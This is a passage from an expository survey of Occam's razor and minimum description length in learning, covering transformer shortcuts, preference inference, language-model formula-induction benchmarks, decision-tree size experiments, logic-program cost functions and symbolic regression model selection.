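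Chen and colleagues also prove that no other learner can guarantee success on all rules up to a given complexity from shorter training strings. If two such rules agree on every training string, any learner must get one of them wrong. This is a good reply to the claim that preferring short rules causes the failure on 0ⁿ1ⁿ, since a learner with a different general preference would have no better guarantee. Yang and colleagues' isolated-context network did better on the same examples only because its designers had restricted what it could read.

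The defence requires examples on which the shortcut fails, and a larger sample from the same source may not contain any. In Aaronson and colleagues' cat and dog photographs, the top-left pixel is always red in training. A rule that relies on this needs no extra bits to correct errors, so a million more photographs with that pixel red would not change its advantage, but a few with it yellow could remove it.

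When the shortcut rarely fails, it takes many examples for minimum description length to favour the intended rule. If the 100-bit shortcut fails on one case in 10,000, encoding its errors adds about 0.0015 bits per example, so the 1,100-bit intended rule gives a shorter total description only after about 680,000 examples. If the teacher deliberately collects difficult cases, so that the shortcut fails on 20 per cent of them, about 1,400 examples are enough, but the teacher has to know or guess what kind of case to collect.

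More variety can also make things worse if the learner cannot represent the intended rule for the harder cases. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to say which points in a random graph are connected. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can follow paths of at most 3ᴸ steps, so one with two layers can follow paths of up to nine steps.

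Standard two-layer transformers trained to tell which points in a network are connected by a path were almost perfect on new random networks of 20 points. On two separate chains of ten points each, they almost never got every pair of points right, although no path in a chain is longer than the nine steps a two-layer transformer can follow. Ye and colleagues traced the failure to training networks with longer paths. The transformer cannot follow those paths, but it can often guess the answer from the number of lines at each point, since points with many lines are usually connected in a random network. Training on these networks strengthened this shortcut even for paths the transformer could have followed.

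The same transformers succeeded on the chains when they were trained without the networks that had paths of more than nine steps. However, training only on easier examples also caused problems. A one-layer model, which can follow three steps, did poorly on three-step paths when it was trained only on paths of up to two steps. It did best when its training examples included paths of up to three steps and none longer, though a small share of longer paths did no harm.

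### Preferences that no behaviour can settle

More data cannot help a learner choose between two rules that agree on everything it could ever observe. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes such a case in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer people's wants from their behaviour. The learner has to infer both a person's reward function and their planner. The reward function scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. The planner turns those wants into behaviour and accounts for all the person's mistakes.

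Suppose someone buys a lottery ticket every week. Any of these pairs accounts for it.

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| To have more money | Overrates small chances |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed list of what to do in each situation |
| To do exactly what they do | Always picks what they want most |
| To avoid exactly what they do | Always picks what they want least |
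| To have less money | Reasons as in the first row, but picks whatever comes out worst |

The first pair is what most people would have in mind. The next three are degenerate because they only restate the behaviour. Yet Armstrong and Mindermann prove that their length is always close to that of the shortest possible pair. Applying any pair's planner to its reward function gives the behaviour, and a short program can turn the behaviour into any of the three degenerate pairs. If these steps add 100 bits and the shortest pair takes a million, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100.

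Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the intended pair is much longer. They argue that it also has to specify which actions are mistakes, and that people's judgements about this vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. This part of the case is weaker, because the intended pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour if people really do have something like a reward function and a planner.

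Even then, the last row of the table is a problem. Reversing both a person's wants and their way of choosing leaves the behaviour unchanged and takes only a few bits to describe. The unreversed version would probably be slightly shorter in an ordinary language, but in another it could be slightly longer, as with green and grue. A difference of a few bits is very weak evidence of whether someone wants money or wants to get rid of it.

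Observing the person for longer does not help, because the argument already assumes that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation. More observation can help with the more familiar problem of agents that always choose the best action for their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that observing such an agent in enough environments can identify its reward function, apart from harmless changes of scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that a reward inferred from sufficiently different environments can transfer to new environments even when the learner cannot fully identify the reward.

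A program that only has to predict what the person does could use any pair in the table. The choice matters if the program acts on the person's behalf, because one using the last row would try to make the person poorer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. They argue that people must already share such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational, and that nobody could have learned them from behaviour alone.

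## Short and long formulas compared on the same problems

The counting argument is a reason to prefer short rules over much longer ones that fit the same examples, while the shortcut argument is a reason for caution, since a short rule may just be an easy one that happens to fit. Batzoglou's INDUCTION benchmark allows a direct comparison, because different language models gave correct answers of very different lengths to the same problems, and Batzoglou tested those answers on new cases.

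### How the problems work

Each problem has several small worlds, most with 5 to 12 objects. An object can have property P, property Q, both or neither, and two kinds of arrow, R and S, run between objects. Some objects are labelled. A model receives all this as lists of facts and has to write a single first-order formula that is true of exactly the labelled objects in every world. First-order formulas combine statements about properties and arrows using "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some".

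One of the planted rules labels an object x if every S-arrow from x leads to an object that has an R-arrow to an object with Q. As a formula, this rule has 15 nodes: one each for "all" and "some", three for the connectives, three for S, R and Q, and seven for the variables. Each world has few objects, so a program can check any answer exactly by going through every object in every world.

The generator that builds the worlds is designed to rule out shortcuts. It keeps a pool of about 1,500 rival formulas, including very simple ones and slightly altered copies of planted rules. It accepts a new world only if at least one rival that fitted all the earlier worlds fails on it. It then discards the whole problem if the labels all fit a single property or arrow, part of the planted rule, or any combination without "all" or "some". The main version of the task has 375 problems, with every fact visible.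 The simplest problems have four worlds each and the hardest have ten.

To test whether correct formulas generalize, Batzoglou drew five new worlds for each problem from the same generator and labelled them with the planted rule. A formula matches a new world only if it gives the right answer for every object in it, so a formula with a 90 per cent chance of being right about each object, independently of the others, would match only 35 per cent of ten-object worlds.

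### A bloated answer beside the planted rule

On a hard problem with the 15-node rule above, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave a 370-node formula that fits every label. The formula branches on general features of the worlds, so it can treat one world differently from another.

Another of GPT-5.2's answers, from a different version of the task, has 539 nodes, while the planted rule has 16. The answer is much like a list of special cases. The formula language has no names for objects or worlds, but a formula can pick out a world by a feature that the others lack. This one first tests whether the world contains an object with an R-arrow to itself and no outgoing S-arrows. If so, it selects everything that such an object has an R-arrow to. If not, it tests whether exactly one object has Q, and if so, it selects every object that has P, has Q or has no outgoing S-arrows. The rest of the formula adds more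 cases.

On an easier problem, GPT-5.4 found the planted rule and GPT-5.2 found a 70-node formula that fits the same worlds.

| Formula | Nodes | Condition for x to have the label |
|---|---|---|
| Planted rule, also GPT-5.4's answer | 15 | Every S-arrow from x leads to an object that has an S-arrow to an object with Q |
| GPT-5.2's answer | 70 | x has no S-arrow to itself; and every S-arrow from x leads to an object with an S-arrow of its own; and either some S-arrow leads to x, or every R-arrow from x leads to an object with an S-arrow of its own; and either x has no outgoing S-arrow, or it has R-arrows to two different objects, or it has Q and no S-arrow leads to it |

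One condition in the long formula is almost the planted rule, but it doesn't require the object at the end of the second arrow to have Q. The other three conditions make up for that omission in the worlds GPT-5.2 was given, but nothing ensures that they will do so in a new world.

The 370-node formula is so bloated that two-part MDL would reject it in favor of listing the labels without a rule. The language has about 14 symbols, so each node takes just under 4 bits. The 15-node rule therefore takes roughly 60 bits and the 370-node formula roughly 1,400. A hard problem has only about 100 labels, which take 100 bits to list one by one.

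### Correct formulas on new worlds

Batzoglou tested 14 models, all available by May 2026: GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, Gemini 3, 3.1 and 3.5 Flash from Google, Grok 4, 4.1 Fast and 4.3 from xAI, DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Hermes 4. GPT-4o solved none of the 375 problems. The figures below are for the six models that solved the most problems with formulas within 25 nodes of the planted rule's length. Each figure is a share of all 375 problems.

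| Model | Solved | Solved with at most one node more than the planted rule | Solved with a longer formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 50.7% | 40.8% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.7% | 12.0% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.5% | 25.3% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34.4% | 30.9% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.0% | 21.1% | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | 14.7% | 9.1% |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 find formulas that fit the labels equally often. But most of GPT-5.2's correct formulas are longer than the planted rule, and the extra length affects how well they work on new worlds.

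Correct formulas with at most one node more than the planted rule matched 77 to 98 per cent of new worlds, depending on the model. Longer correct formulas matched 7 to 73 per cent, but the two ends of that range are unreliable because one is based on about six formulas and the other on about three. The figures for GPT-5.4 are more reliable because it produced about 95 shorter correct formulas and 68 longer ones. The shorter ones matched 92.6 per cent of new worlds and the longer ones 24.8 per cent.

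Those figures understate how accurate the longer formulas are on individual objects. If errors on different objects were independent, a formula that matched 24.8 per cent of ten-object worlds would classify about 87 per cent of the objects correctly. The list of multiples of 7 was about as accurate on the numbers from 1,001 to 2,000, although it got every multiple of 7 in that range wrong.

The compact group also mixes exact copies of the planted rule, which match every new world automatically, with formulas shorter than the planted rule, which may be shortcuts. In one problem, the 20-node planted rule selects objects that have neither P nor Q and have an R-arrow to an object with P but not Q. Grok 4 and GPT-5.2 both answered with a 13-node formula that selects objects with neither property and at least one outgoing S-arrow. This formula fits all the worlds they saw, but it uses the wrong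 kind of arrow.

These very short formulas may do worse on new worlds. In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 had the lowest match rates for compact formulas, at 78 to 79 per cent, and at least a third of their compact formulas were shorter than the planted rule. Grok 4 had the highest match rate, 97.7 per cent, and about 7 per cent of its compact formulas were that short. But the comparison covered only eight models, which differ in many other ways.

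### Controlling for difficulty

Models may produce long formulas mainly on hard problems, where any answer is more likely to be wrong, so the difference between short and long formulas could reflect difficulty alone. To account for this, Batzoglou compared correct answers that different models gave to the same problem, leaving out exact copies of the planted rule.

On problems with both compact and bloated answers, the compact formulas matched 86.9 per cent of new worlds and the bloated ones matched 12.5 per cent. "Bloated" here appears to include any formula more than one node longer than the planted rule, a much lower threshold than the usual 25 extra nodes. The February version gave similar figures for 42 such problems. The compact formula did better on 88 per cent of them and worse on 5 per cent.

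This is good evidence that difficulty does not explain the difference. It does not show that compact formulas closely approximate the planted rule. Many compact answers are probably the planted rule written differently. Batzoglou did not check formulas for full equivalence, so the figures do not distinguish equivalent formulas from different rules that happened to match.

Another comparison took the shortest and longest correct answers to each problem, regardless of the planted rule's length. The shortest answers matched 36.4 percentage points more of the new worlds (confidence interval 29 to 44). The gap is smaller than in the other comparison, probably because even the longest correct answer was compact on many problems. But this comparison is more relevant to using length as a test, because someone who doesn't know the intended concept can't tell whether a formula is within one node of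 it, but can collect several formulas that fit and pick the shortest.

The short and long answers to a problem usually came from different models, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the models. For the contrastive version of the task, Batzoglou ran a regression that controlled for both the problem and the model. Each extra node was associated with a drop of 0.24 percentage points in the share of new worlds matched, or about 6 points for 25 nodes.

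### When short rivals survive

The contrastive version works like the game Zendo, in which players see examples that follow a secret rule and examples that break it. Each of its 200 problems has about eight "yes" worlds and two "no" worlds. A formula must match every label in each "yes" world and get at least one label wrong in each "no" world. The generator labels each "no" world with a tempting wrong rule that fits all the "yes" worlds, so a model that settles on that rule will fail.

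Models did well at this, and the best solved about four in five problems. But the formulas that solved a problem hardly ever worked on new "yes" worlds. Even formulas close to the planted formula's length, or shorter, matched only 7 to 17 per cent of these worlds. When compared within the same problems, compact formulas matched 6.4 per cent and longer ones 1.7 per cent, so shorter formulas did better but were still nearly always wrong on new "yes" worlds.

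In one of these problems, the planted rule has 18 nodes. It selects x if some object with P or Q has S-arrows only to objects that have an S-arrow to x. GPT-5.2 answered with "x has Q or an outgoing R-arrow", and Grok 4 with "x has P or an outgoing R-arrow". Both answers have eight nodes and meet every requirement of the problem. If shorter rules are preferred, these two wrong rules tie, and both rank above the planted one.

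The two versions differ in how the generator builds the worlds. When every fact is visible and there are no "no" worlds, the generator keeps adding worlds that eliminate rival formulas and discards any problem that a simple formula solves. In the contrastive version, it leaves two to four rivals that fit all the "yes" worlds, so that the "no" worlds can rule them out. Batzoglou notes that this produces "yes" worlds that simple formulas can fit more easily. The strong result for short formulas therefore depends on examples chosen to eliminate short rivals. It supports trusting a short rule once the examples have adequately tested for shortcuts. A teacher who collects examples without that care is closer to the contrastive case.

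### "Some" in place of "all"

A size budget limits only the length of an answer, so it does not rule out answers that are too simple. A third version of the task hides a fifth of the facts about arrows from the model and counts a formula as valid if some way of filling in the missing facts makes it fit. When the planted rule contained "all", 81 per cent of GPT-5.2's failed or over-budget answers used only "some", as did 74 per cent of Gemini 3's and 70 per cent of Grok 4's.

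Suppose the planted rule is that every R-arrow from x leads to an object with an S-arrow to an object with P. A typical replacement is that some R-arrow from x leads to an object with P. The replacement has eight nodes instead of 15, and it requires only one of x's R-neighbours to meet its condition, while the planted rule requires all of them to meet its own.

These answers are simpler in kind but not always shorter. On one rule of this type, GPT-5.2 gave an incorrect formula that used only "some" but was 46 nodes longer than the planted rule. It joined several narrow conditions with "or", each relying on a different neighbour, and still did not fit the worlds. A formula can be too long, as measured by its node count, while its individual conditions are too simple.

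Occam's razor applies only to rules that fit the examples, so an answer that doesn't fit them is not a counterexample. These failures show why a formula's fit should be checked before its shortness counts in its favor. On a fully visible problem where the planted rule had 15 nodes, GPT-5.2 proposed a nine-node formula that fitted only one of the worlds it had seen.

### Rules for exceptions

*ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) describes a companion benchmark in which models write rules about exceptions. Each of its 600 problems starts with a default, a rule that normally holds, such as "an object with an R-arrow to an object with P has Q." Some objects in the worlds break the default, and the model has to write a formula that defines which objects are exceptions. The answer is valid if the default holds for every other object in every world. Valid answers with fewer exceptions are better, and a solver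 computes the smallest possible number for each world.

In this task, a short formula can be valid but useless. The formula "x has P or x does not have P" has six nodes and is true of everything, so it repairs any default by making every object an exception. This problem can be detected from the number of exceptions but not from the formula's length.

Batzoglou tested 11 models and compared their valid formulas on five new worlds per problem. The table shows results for two of the models on problems where every fact is visible. Added exceptions are the increase in unnecessary exceptions per world from the original worlds to the new ones, counting only formulas that stayed valid.

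| Size of formula | GPT-5.4, still valid | GPT-5.4, added exceptions | GPT-5.2, still valid | GPT-5.2, added exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 nodes | 100% | 1.9 | 97% | 1.7 |
| 15 to 29 nodes | 77% | 0.4 | 65% | 0.9 |
| 30 nodes or more | 15% | 0.6 | 17% | 0.8 |

The smallest formulas stayed valid most often in almost every comparison. Their advantage was largest on problems where the repair had to work however the missing facts turned out. There, 67 to 97 per cent of formulas under 15 nodes stayed valid, depending on the model, against 6 to 31 per cent of those with 15 to 29 nodes. Small formulas probably stay valid because they cover broad classes of objects, which is also why they mark too many exceptions. Batzoglou concludes that very small formulas underfit, very large ones are brittle and moderate ones generally degrade least, which is true of the number of exceptions but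 not of validity.

On problems that several models solved, formulas no longer than the generator's own rule stayed valid 85 per cent of the time, and longer ones 28 per cent. The longer formulas that stayed valid added fewer exceptions, 0.52 per world against 0.95, but this comparison favours longer formulas because it excludes the 72 per cent of them that failed.

The same trade-off appears between GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5.4's valid formulas averaged 66 nodes and marked 0.42 unnecessary exceptions per world, but only a quarter of its answers were valid on new worlds. Grok 4.1 Fast's averaged 11 nodes and marked 1.51 unnecessary exceptions per world, but 82 per cent of its answers were valid on new worlds. Which model is preferable depends on whether an unnecessary exception does more harm than a default that fails.

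The exception benchmark is weaker evidence about intended concepts because its problems have no single right answer. The generator plants a rule in each problem, but Batzoglou treats that rule as a reference point, and models sometimes find valid rules with fewer exceptions.

### Limits of the design

INDUCTION tests formulas only in-distribution. A formula equivalent to the planted rule will be right in any world, but a compact formula that differs from the rule and happened to match five new worlds might fail in others. Nobody has shown how such formulas would do in worlds with 50 objects, or with many more arrows per object.

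The planted rules are also short by construction. They come from about 200 templates with at most two nested layers of "all" and "some", and those in the examples have 15 to 20 nodes. If every target is short, a long formula that fits is likely to be wrong before anyone tests it. A benchmark whose planted rules had 80 nodes might give a different result, since any 15-node formula that fitted its examples would be a shortcut.

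The small set of templates may also explain how short formulas succeed with so little data. An easy problem has about 36 labels, and listing them takes fewer bits than writing out a 15-node rule symbol by symbol, so under that code MDL would favor having no rule. But only 60 formulas met the conditions for a planted rule on easy problems, and naming one of 60 takes about 6 bits. In a code suited to the benchmark, the planted rule is therefore much shorter than the list of labels. Models do not receive the 60 formulas, but they write in the same vocabulary as the person who designed them, and length should work best when the vocabulary is shared.

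The vocabulary also makes patches long, because it has no names for objects. Names are available in *DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026), whose tasks use theories built from the Gene Ontology, a curated database of what gene products do. In some of the tasks, an observation contradicts one of the theory's predictions, and the solver has to add an exception that withdraws the prediction without disturbing any others. An exception that names only the observed case is enough to pass. Simple automatic repairs solved all 336 tasks in the test set, including the 36 that require an exception.

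Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with a theory that predicts all birds fly and an observation of one penguin that does not. The exception could cover that penguin, all penguins or all birds. Each version needs a single condition, so length cannot show that the exception should cover all penguins. They propose a stricter test that would measure an exception's reach directly by adding other cases, some of which should share the exception. The solver sees the facts about these cases but must work out which ones the exception should cover, while preserving all the remaining predictions.

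INDUCTION's usual budget allows a formula up to 25 nodes longer than the planted rule. Applying it requires the planted rule's length, which nobody has when the intended concept is unknown. The budget is also loose: on a hard problem with a 15-node rule, it allows a 40-node formula, which takes about 150 bits to encode, more than the labels do. Comparing the shortest and longest correct answers avoids both drawbacks but requires several answers to every problem.

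Finally, the link between length and failure is a correlation. Length itself does no harm, since adding a redundant clause to a formula doesn't change its answers. A long formula may be a sign that the model failed to find the rule and covered cases one at a time. Length would still be a useful warning in that case, but forcing a model to shorten its answer might not lead it to the rule. There are two separate questions: whether learners do better when they search for the smallest rule, and whether language models prefer short explanations.

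## Does asking a learner for the smallest rule make it more accurate?

Batzoglou compared formulas that language models had already found, so the comparison doesn't show whether a learner becomes more accurate when it searches for the smallest rule that fits. Researchers have tested this since the 1990s, first with decision trees and later with logic programs and equations, and their results conflict.

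### Growing every decision tree

A decision tree classifies a case through a series of tests. Each test checks one attribute, and its outcome leads either to another test or to a leaf, which gives the label. Most programs that learn trees try to keep the number of tests small, but they add tests one at a time and rarely find the smallest tree.

In *Exploring the Decision Forest* (1994), Murphy and Pazzani instead built every decision tree that fit the training cases. This was possible only for tiny problems, even on a massively parallel computer. Their main problem had five yes-or-no attributes, and so 32 possible cases. The intended concept was "X, Y and Z all hold, or A and B both hold", which needs a tree with at least eight tests. In each of 100 trials, they trained on 20 cases and tested on the other 12.

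Thousands of trees fitted a typical sample. On average, 377 of them had eight tests, and about 18 of those captured the concept. Another 5,069 had 13 tests, and about 67 of those captured it. A tree picked at random from those that fitted therefore had about a 5 per cent chance of capturing the concept if it had eight tests, and about a 1 per cent chance if it had 13.

Average error rose steadily as trees grew from seven tests to 16, as Occam's razor predicts. But among smaller trees, those with five tests were more accurate on average than those with four, and those with seven were more accurate than those with six.

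No tree with fewer than eight tests can capture this concept. Yet when Murphy and Pazzani ran 1,000 more trials, the smallest tree that fitted the training data had fewer than eight tests in 999 of them, so a learner that always returned the smallest tree would have found a shortcut almost every time. More data did not remove the problem. When they trained on 31 of the 32 cases, any fitting tree with fewer than eight tests had to be wrong about the last case, because getting all 32 right takes at least eight tests.

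Of two trees picked at random from those that fit the sample, the smaller was still more likely to be the more accurate, and its advantage generally grew with the difference in size. Returning the smallest tree was also better than always returning one that was larger by some fixed number of tests. But the best size depended on the sample. When the smallest fitting tree had six tests, a random fitting tree with eight was more accurate than a six-test tree 56 per cent of the time and equally accurate 21 per cent of the time. When the smallest had five tests, five was the best size, so a learner should not always have returned an eight-test tree, even if it knew that the concept needed eight tests.

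For two simpler concepts, "A holds" and "A and B both hold", the smallest trees were the most accurate. Murphy and Pazzani concluded that a learner with no knowledge of the concept should prefer small trees. Preferring large trees would not help with complex concepts, because far too many large trees fit any sample.

### Adding branches that the examples do not need

Webb (1996), in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, enlarged finished decision trees without changing their answers on any training example. If smaller trees predict better, the enlarged trees should have been less accurate than the originals.

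The trees came from C4.5, a widely used learning program. In Webb's illustration, each example has two numerical attributes, A and B. The three "yes" examples all have A at 5 or below, and the "no" examples all have A above 5. The single test "is A at most 5?" separates them, so C4.5 stops there. But the resulting tree also answers "yes" when A is at most 5 and B is above 5, even though no training example lies in that region and all five examples with B above 5 are "no".

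Webb's procedure searches for empty regions like this one and compares the evidence for each possible label. It scores a label as (P + 1)/(T + 2), where T is the number of examples that share some property with the region and P is the number of those with that label. All three examples with a low A are "yes", so "yes" scores 4/5, or 0.80. All five examples with a high B are "no", so "no" scores 6/7, or 0.86. Because "no" scores higher, the procedure adds a second test that changes the answer in the empty region to "no".

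Webb applied it to 13 data sets, mostly medical, and randomly split each into training and test cases 100 times. The table gives averages for four of these data sets. C4.5 had already pruned the trees, removing branches with too little support.

| Data set | Nodes before | Nodes after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland heart disease | 44.6 | 68.3 | 74.1% | 74.8% |
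| Glass type | 36.6 | 61.0 | 74.4% | 75.4% |
| Pima diabetes | 112.0 | 163.9 | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Hypothyroid | 23.6 | 37.1 | 99.51% | 99.46% |

In 26 comparisons covering both pruned and unpruned trees, accuracy rose significantly in 15 and fell significantly in two, both on the hypothyroid data. The trees typically grew by about half. The gains were small, averaging about 0.7 percentage points for unpruned trees and 0.4 for pruned ones.

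The new branches correct no training case, so they are not patches, and each one is based on examples from elsewhere in the data, so they are not arbitrary. The result is evidence against the claim that when two trees give the same answers on every training case, the smaller will usually predict better. Webb did not argue that complexity is good in itself. On eight of the 13 data sets, the most accurate trees were ones that C4.5 had pruned before the procedure added branches.

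Needham and Dowe replied in 2001 that the number of nodes was the wrong measure, and that message length does predict a tree's accuracy. Their objection to counting nodes is reasonable, since some nodes take longer to describe than others, but it doesn't fully answer Webb. An extra branch lengthens the description of the tree and removes no exceptions, so MDL would leave it out. Webb had already pointed out that minimum message length, in its usual form, would also leave it out.

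Later work did not settle whether smaller trees are more accurate. *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming* (Hocquette and Cropper, 2026) cites a 2007 study by Esmeir and Markovitch that found evidence in favour of small trees. It also cites a 2011 argument by Zahálka and Železný that overfitting, or fitting accidents in the training data, depends on how many rules a learner tries and not on how complex they are. That agrees with the proof of the Occam bound, which depends only on the number of rules.

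Webb also describes a 1995 follow-up by Murphy, which found that preferring small trees worked well when a small tree best described the concept, and preferring large trees worked well when a large one did. One would expect this from Schaffer's conservation law. The choice between these preferences should therefore depend on which suits the tasks people actually set.

### Why the search has to be exact

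A cost function is the score that a learner tries to minimise, such as the number of training mistakes or the size of the rule. C4.5 and most older programs use such scores only to choose the next piece of a rule. The finished rule may be far from the one with the lowest score, and its accuracy depends on the search as well as the score.

*The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2024) compared a popular method for learning equations with an exhaustive search of all equations up to a length limit. It reports that the popular method never found the best equation in 50 runs on each of two data sets. A poor search can also improve accuracy by accident, because a learner that fails to find the rule with the fewest training mistakes may avoid fitting noise.

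Murphy and Pazzani avoided this problem by building every tree, but only for tiny tasks. Hocquette and Cropper avoided it on a much larger scale with Popper, a program that learns logical rules. Popper generates small rules, tests them on the examples and passes the promising ones to a solver, which finds the combination with the lowest cost. Popper ran without a time limit, so it always returned a program with the lowest cost among those the task allowed. Each task allowed the same programs under every cost function, so any difference in accuracy came from the cost function or from how Popper chose between programs of equal cost.

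### Seven cost functions on 25 domains

The study covered more than 1,000 tasks in 25 domains, including chess endgames, visual puzzles, drug design and editing text strings. It measured a program's size by counting its literals, which are every condition and conclusion in its rules.

Three of the seven cost functions matter most here. The first counts training mistakes and ignores size. The second also minimises mistakes but uses size to break ties. The third, which the paper calls MDL, adds the number of mistakes to the number of literals.

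| Candidate | Mistakes | Literals | Mistakes plus literals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short rule | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Medium rule | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Long rule | 0 | 9 | 9 |

If the learner only counts mistakes, the medium and long rules tie, and it may return either. The tie-break selects the medium rule, and MDL selects the short one. The other four cost functions prioritize one kind of mistake over the other, with or without the tie-break, and were less accurate overall.

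| Cost function | Mean accuracy on test cases | Domains in which it ranked first, including ties |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes only | 88% | 7 |
| Mistakes, then size | 87% | 15 |
| MDL | 83% | 10 |

The tie-break ranked first most often but didn't raise average accuracy. Its gains were usually small, and in a few domains it lowered accuracy by more. It raised accuracy by 1 percentage point on Zendo and lowered it by 4 points on predicting the properties of drugs for Alzheimer's disease. In many domains it made no difference. For a set of tasks on lists of numbers, this was because the longer programs only contained redundant conditions that didn't change their answers.

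The tie-break helped most when there was little data. With fewer than 10 positive examples (cases labelled "yes"), learners that broke ties by size were more accurate than those that did not, probably because many different programs fit so few examples.

MDL did worst with fewer than 10 positive examples and best with more than 100. This is because it minimizes the number of literals in a program plus the number of mistakes the program makes. An empty program answers "no" to everything and makes one mistake for each positive example. Adding a rule lowers the total only if the rule covers more positive examples than its literals and wrongly covered negative examples combined. The string-editing tasks have five positive examples each, so no program with five or more literals can beat the empty one. On a task about battery faults in a satellite, with nine positive examples, MDL learned nothing.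 Kearns and colleagues saw the opposite in small samples, where MDL accepted hundreds of unnecessary boundaries.

Hocquette and Cropper also compared synthetic domains with domains drawn from real data. The tie-break made a statistically significant difference only on the synthetic ones, usually for the better. They suggest this is because people who construct a task tend to give it a simple answer.

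Small programs were especially helpful when the answer was recursive, meaning that the program calls itself. To find the last letter of a word, for example, a recursive program can keep removing the first letter until only one remains. Without recursion, the program needs a separate clause for each word length and fails on any word longer than those in the examples. Minimising size steers the learner towards the recursive rule, which works for every length. On the string-editing tasks, the tie-break raised accuracy by 2 points when the learner otherwise judged programs only by their number of mistakes.

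### A finer code for logical rules

Counting one unit for each literal and one for each mistake roughly approximates a description length. Hocquette and Cropper acknowledge that other encodings are possible. *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length* (Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues, 2025) compared the same unit count with a full message length in bits.

The message first encodes how the program's conditions are arranged, which conditions they are, and how reliable the program's answers are. Conditions that hold for many things get shorter codewords, which favours general programs. The message then encodes which of all possible cases are the training examples, along with their labels.

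The message-length code must identify the examples as well as the rule, which prevents a learner from answering "yes" to everything. Suppose a learner is given 2, 3 and 5, all labelled "yes", from the numbers 0 to 9. The rule "every number" fits them with no conditions and no mistakes, so it scores better than "prime numbers" on the unit count. In the message-length code, naming "prime" takes about 2 bits, and identifying which three of the four primes below 10 appeared takes another 2 bits. Under "every number", identifying three numbers out of ten takes 6.9 bits. The rest of the message is the same for both rules, so the message is about 3 bits shorter with "prime numbers".

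To compare the two measures without a search affecting the results, Sharma and colleagues generated 10,000 random programs for each task and used each measure to choose among them. They scored the chosen programs by balanced accuracy, which gives "yes" and "no" cases equal weight. On 30 standard tasks, they found no significant difference between the measures. They also found none when they added random errors to between 10 and 50 per cent of the labels.

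Choosing rules by message length did better when training examples were few or mostly of one kind. Its advantage was significant at all eight training sizes, from one example to 500, and was largest, at 6.8 percentage points, with a single example. In a separate experiment with a real search, it gained 9.2 points when all the training examples were positive and 25.9 points when all were negative.

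This suggests that MDL does poorly with few examples partly because of the unit count, rather than the principle of minimising description length. But Sharma and colleagues compared message length only with the unit count, not with a learner that just minimises mistakes, which had the highest average accuracy in Hocquette and Cropper's study. Their search is also not guaranteed to find the program with the shortest message.

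### Choosing an equation and searching for one

Symbolic regression finds an equation that fits numerical data. The usual method is genetic programming, which keeps a population of equations and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. Researchers traditionally set it to minimise both the error and the number of nodes in the equation. This produces a list with the most accurate equation of each size, and the user picks one by a rule of thumb. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) argues that such procedures have no rigorous justification, although the choice of procedure can change the result completely.

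Description length measures error and complexity on one scale. *Guiding Multi-Objective Genetic Programming with Description Length Improves Symbolic Regression Solutions* (Kronberger, de França and colleagues, 2026) uses a code in which an equation with k symbols, n of them different, takes k log₂ n bits, plus extra bits for its constants. For example, m × v × v / 2 has six symbols apart from the constant, four of them different, so it takes 12 bits, plus 1 bit for the 2. Constants that the learner fits to the data take more bits if they have to be precise.

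Kronberger and colleagues compared this measure with the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), two standard ways to choose a model. Both penalise an equation only for the number of values fitted to the data, so adding a sine or another variable doesn't increase the penalty. They used 34 data sets, some of which were versions of the same problem with different amounts of noise or data, and ran the search 100 times on each. They tested description length in three roles.

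| Role of description length | Result |
|---|---|
| Choosing one equation after a search on error and size | Beat the choice made by AIC with a probability of 89%, and by BIC with a probability of 73% |
| Serving as a target of the search alongside error | Found equations with shorter descriptions but the same accuracy on test data |
| Serving as the only target of the search | Lost to the first method with a probability of 76% |

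BIC worked as well as description length for choosing the final equation once the researchers added the same penalty for symbols to it. The benefit therefore came mainly from penalizing an equation's structure rather than from the exact size of the penalty for its fitted numbers.

When the search selected equations by description length alone, short, inaccurate equations quickly filled the population and the search stopped making progress. On one benchmark with 100 observations, the first method's equations typically accounted for over 99 per cent of the variation in the test data, while the equations from this search accounted for 74 per cent. Errors that large add more than 100 bits to the description of the data, probably more than a longer, more accurate equation would have added. The search therefore probably failed to find the equation with the shortest description, so its poor accuracy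 is not evidence against that equation.

In *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026) compared selection criteria without running a search. For each of seven known equations, they generated 100 noisy observations and made 100 rival equations by replacing a random part of the true equation with a random expression. Every rival fitted the observations better than the true equation did. On six of the seven problems, the equations that MDL ranked highest had the lowest test error or close to it. MDL and BIC were also the most likely to select the true equation.

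This is the most direct evidence among these studies that description length can identify an intended rule and not just an accurate one. But the way the rivals were made favours MDL. Inserting a random expression usually lengthens an equation, so most rivals were probably the true equation with unnecessary parts added. The test contained few short, plausible alternatives like the small trees that misled learners in Murphy and Pazzani's experiment.

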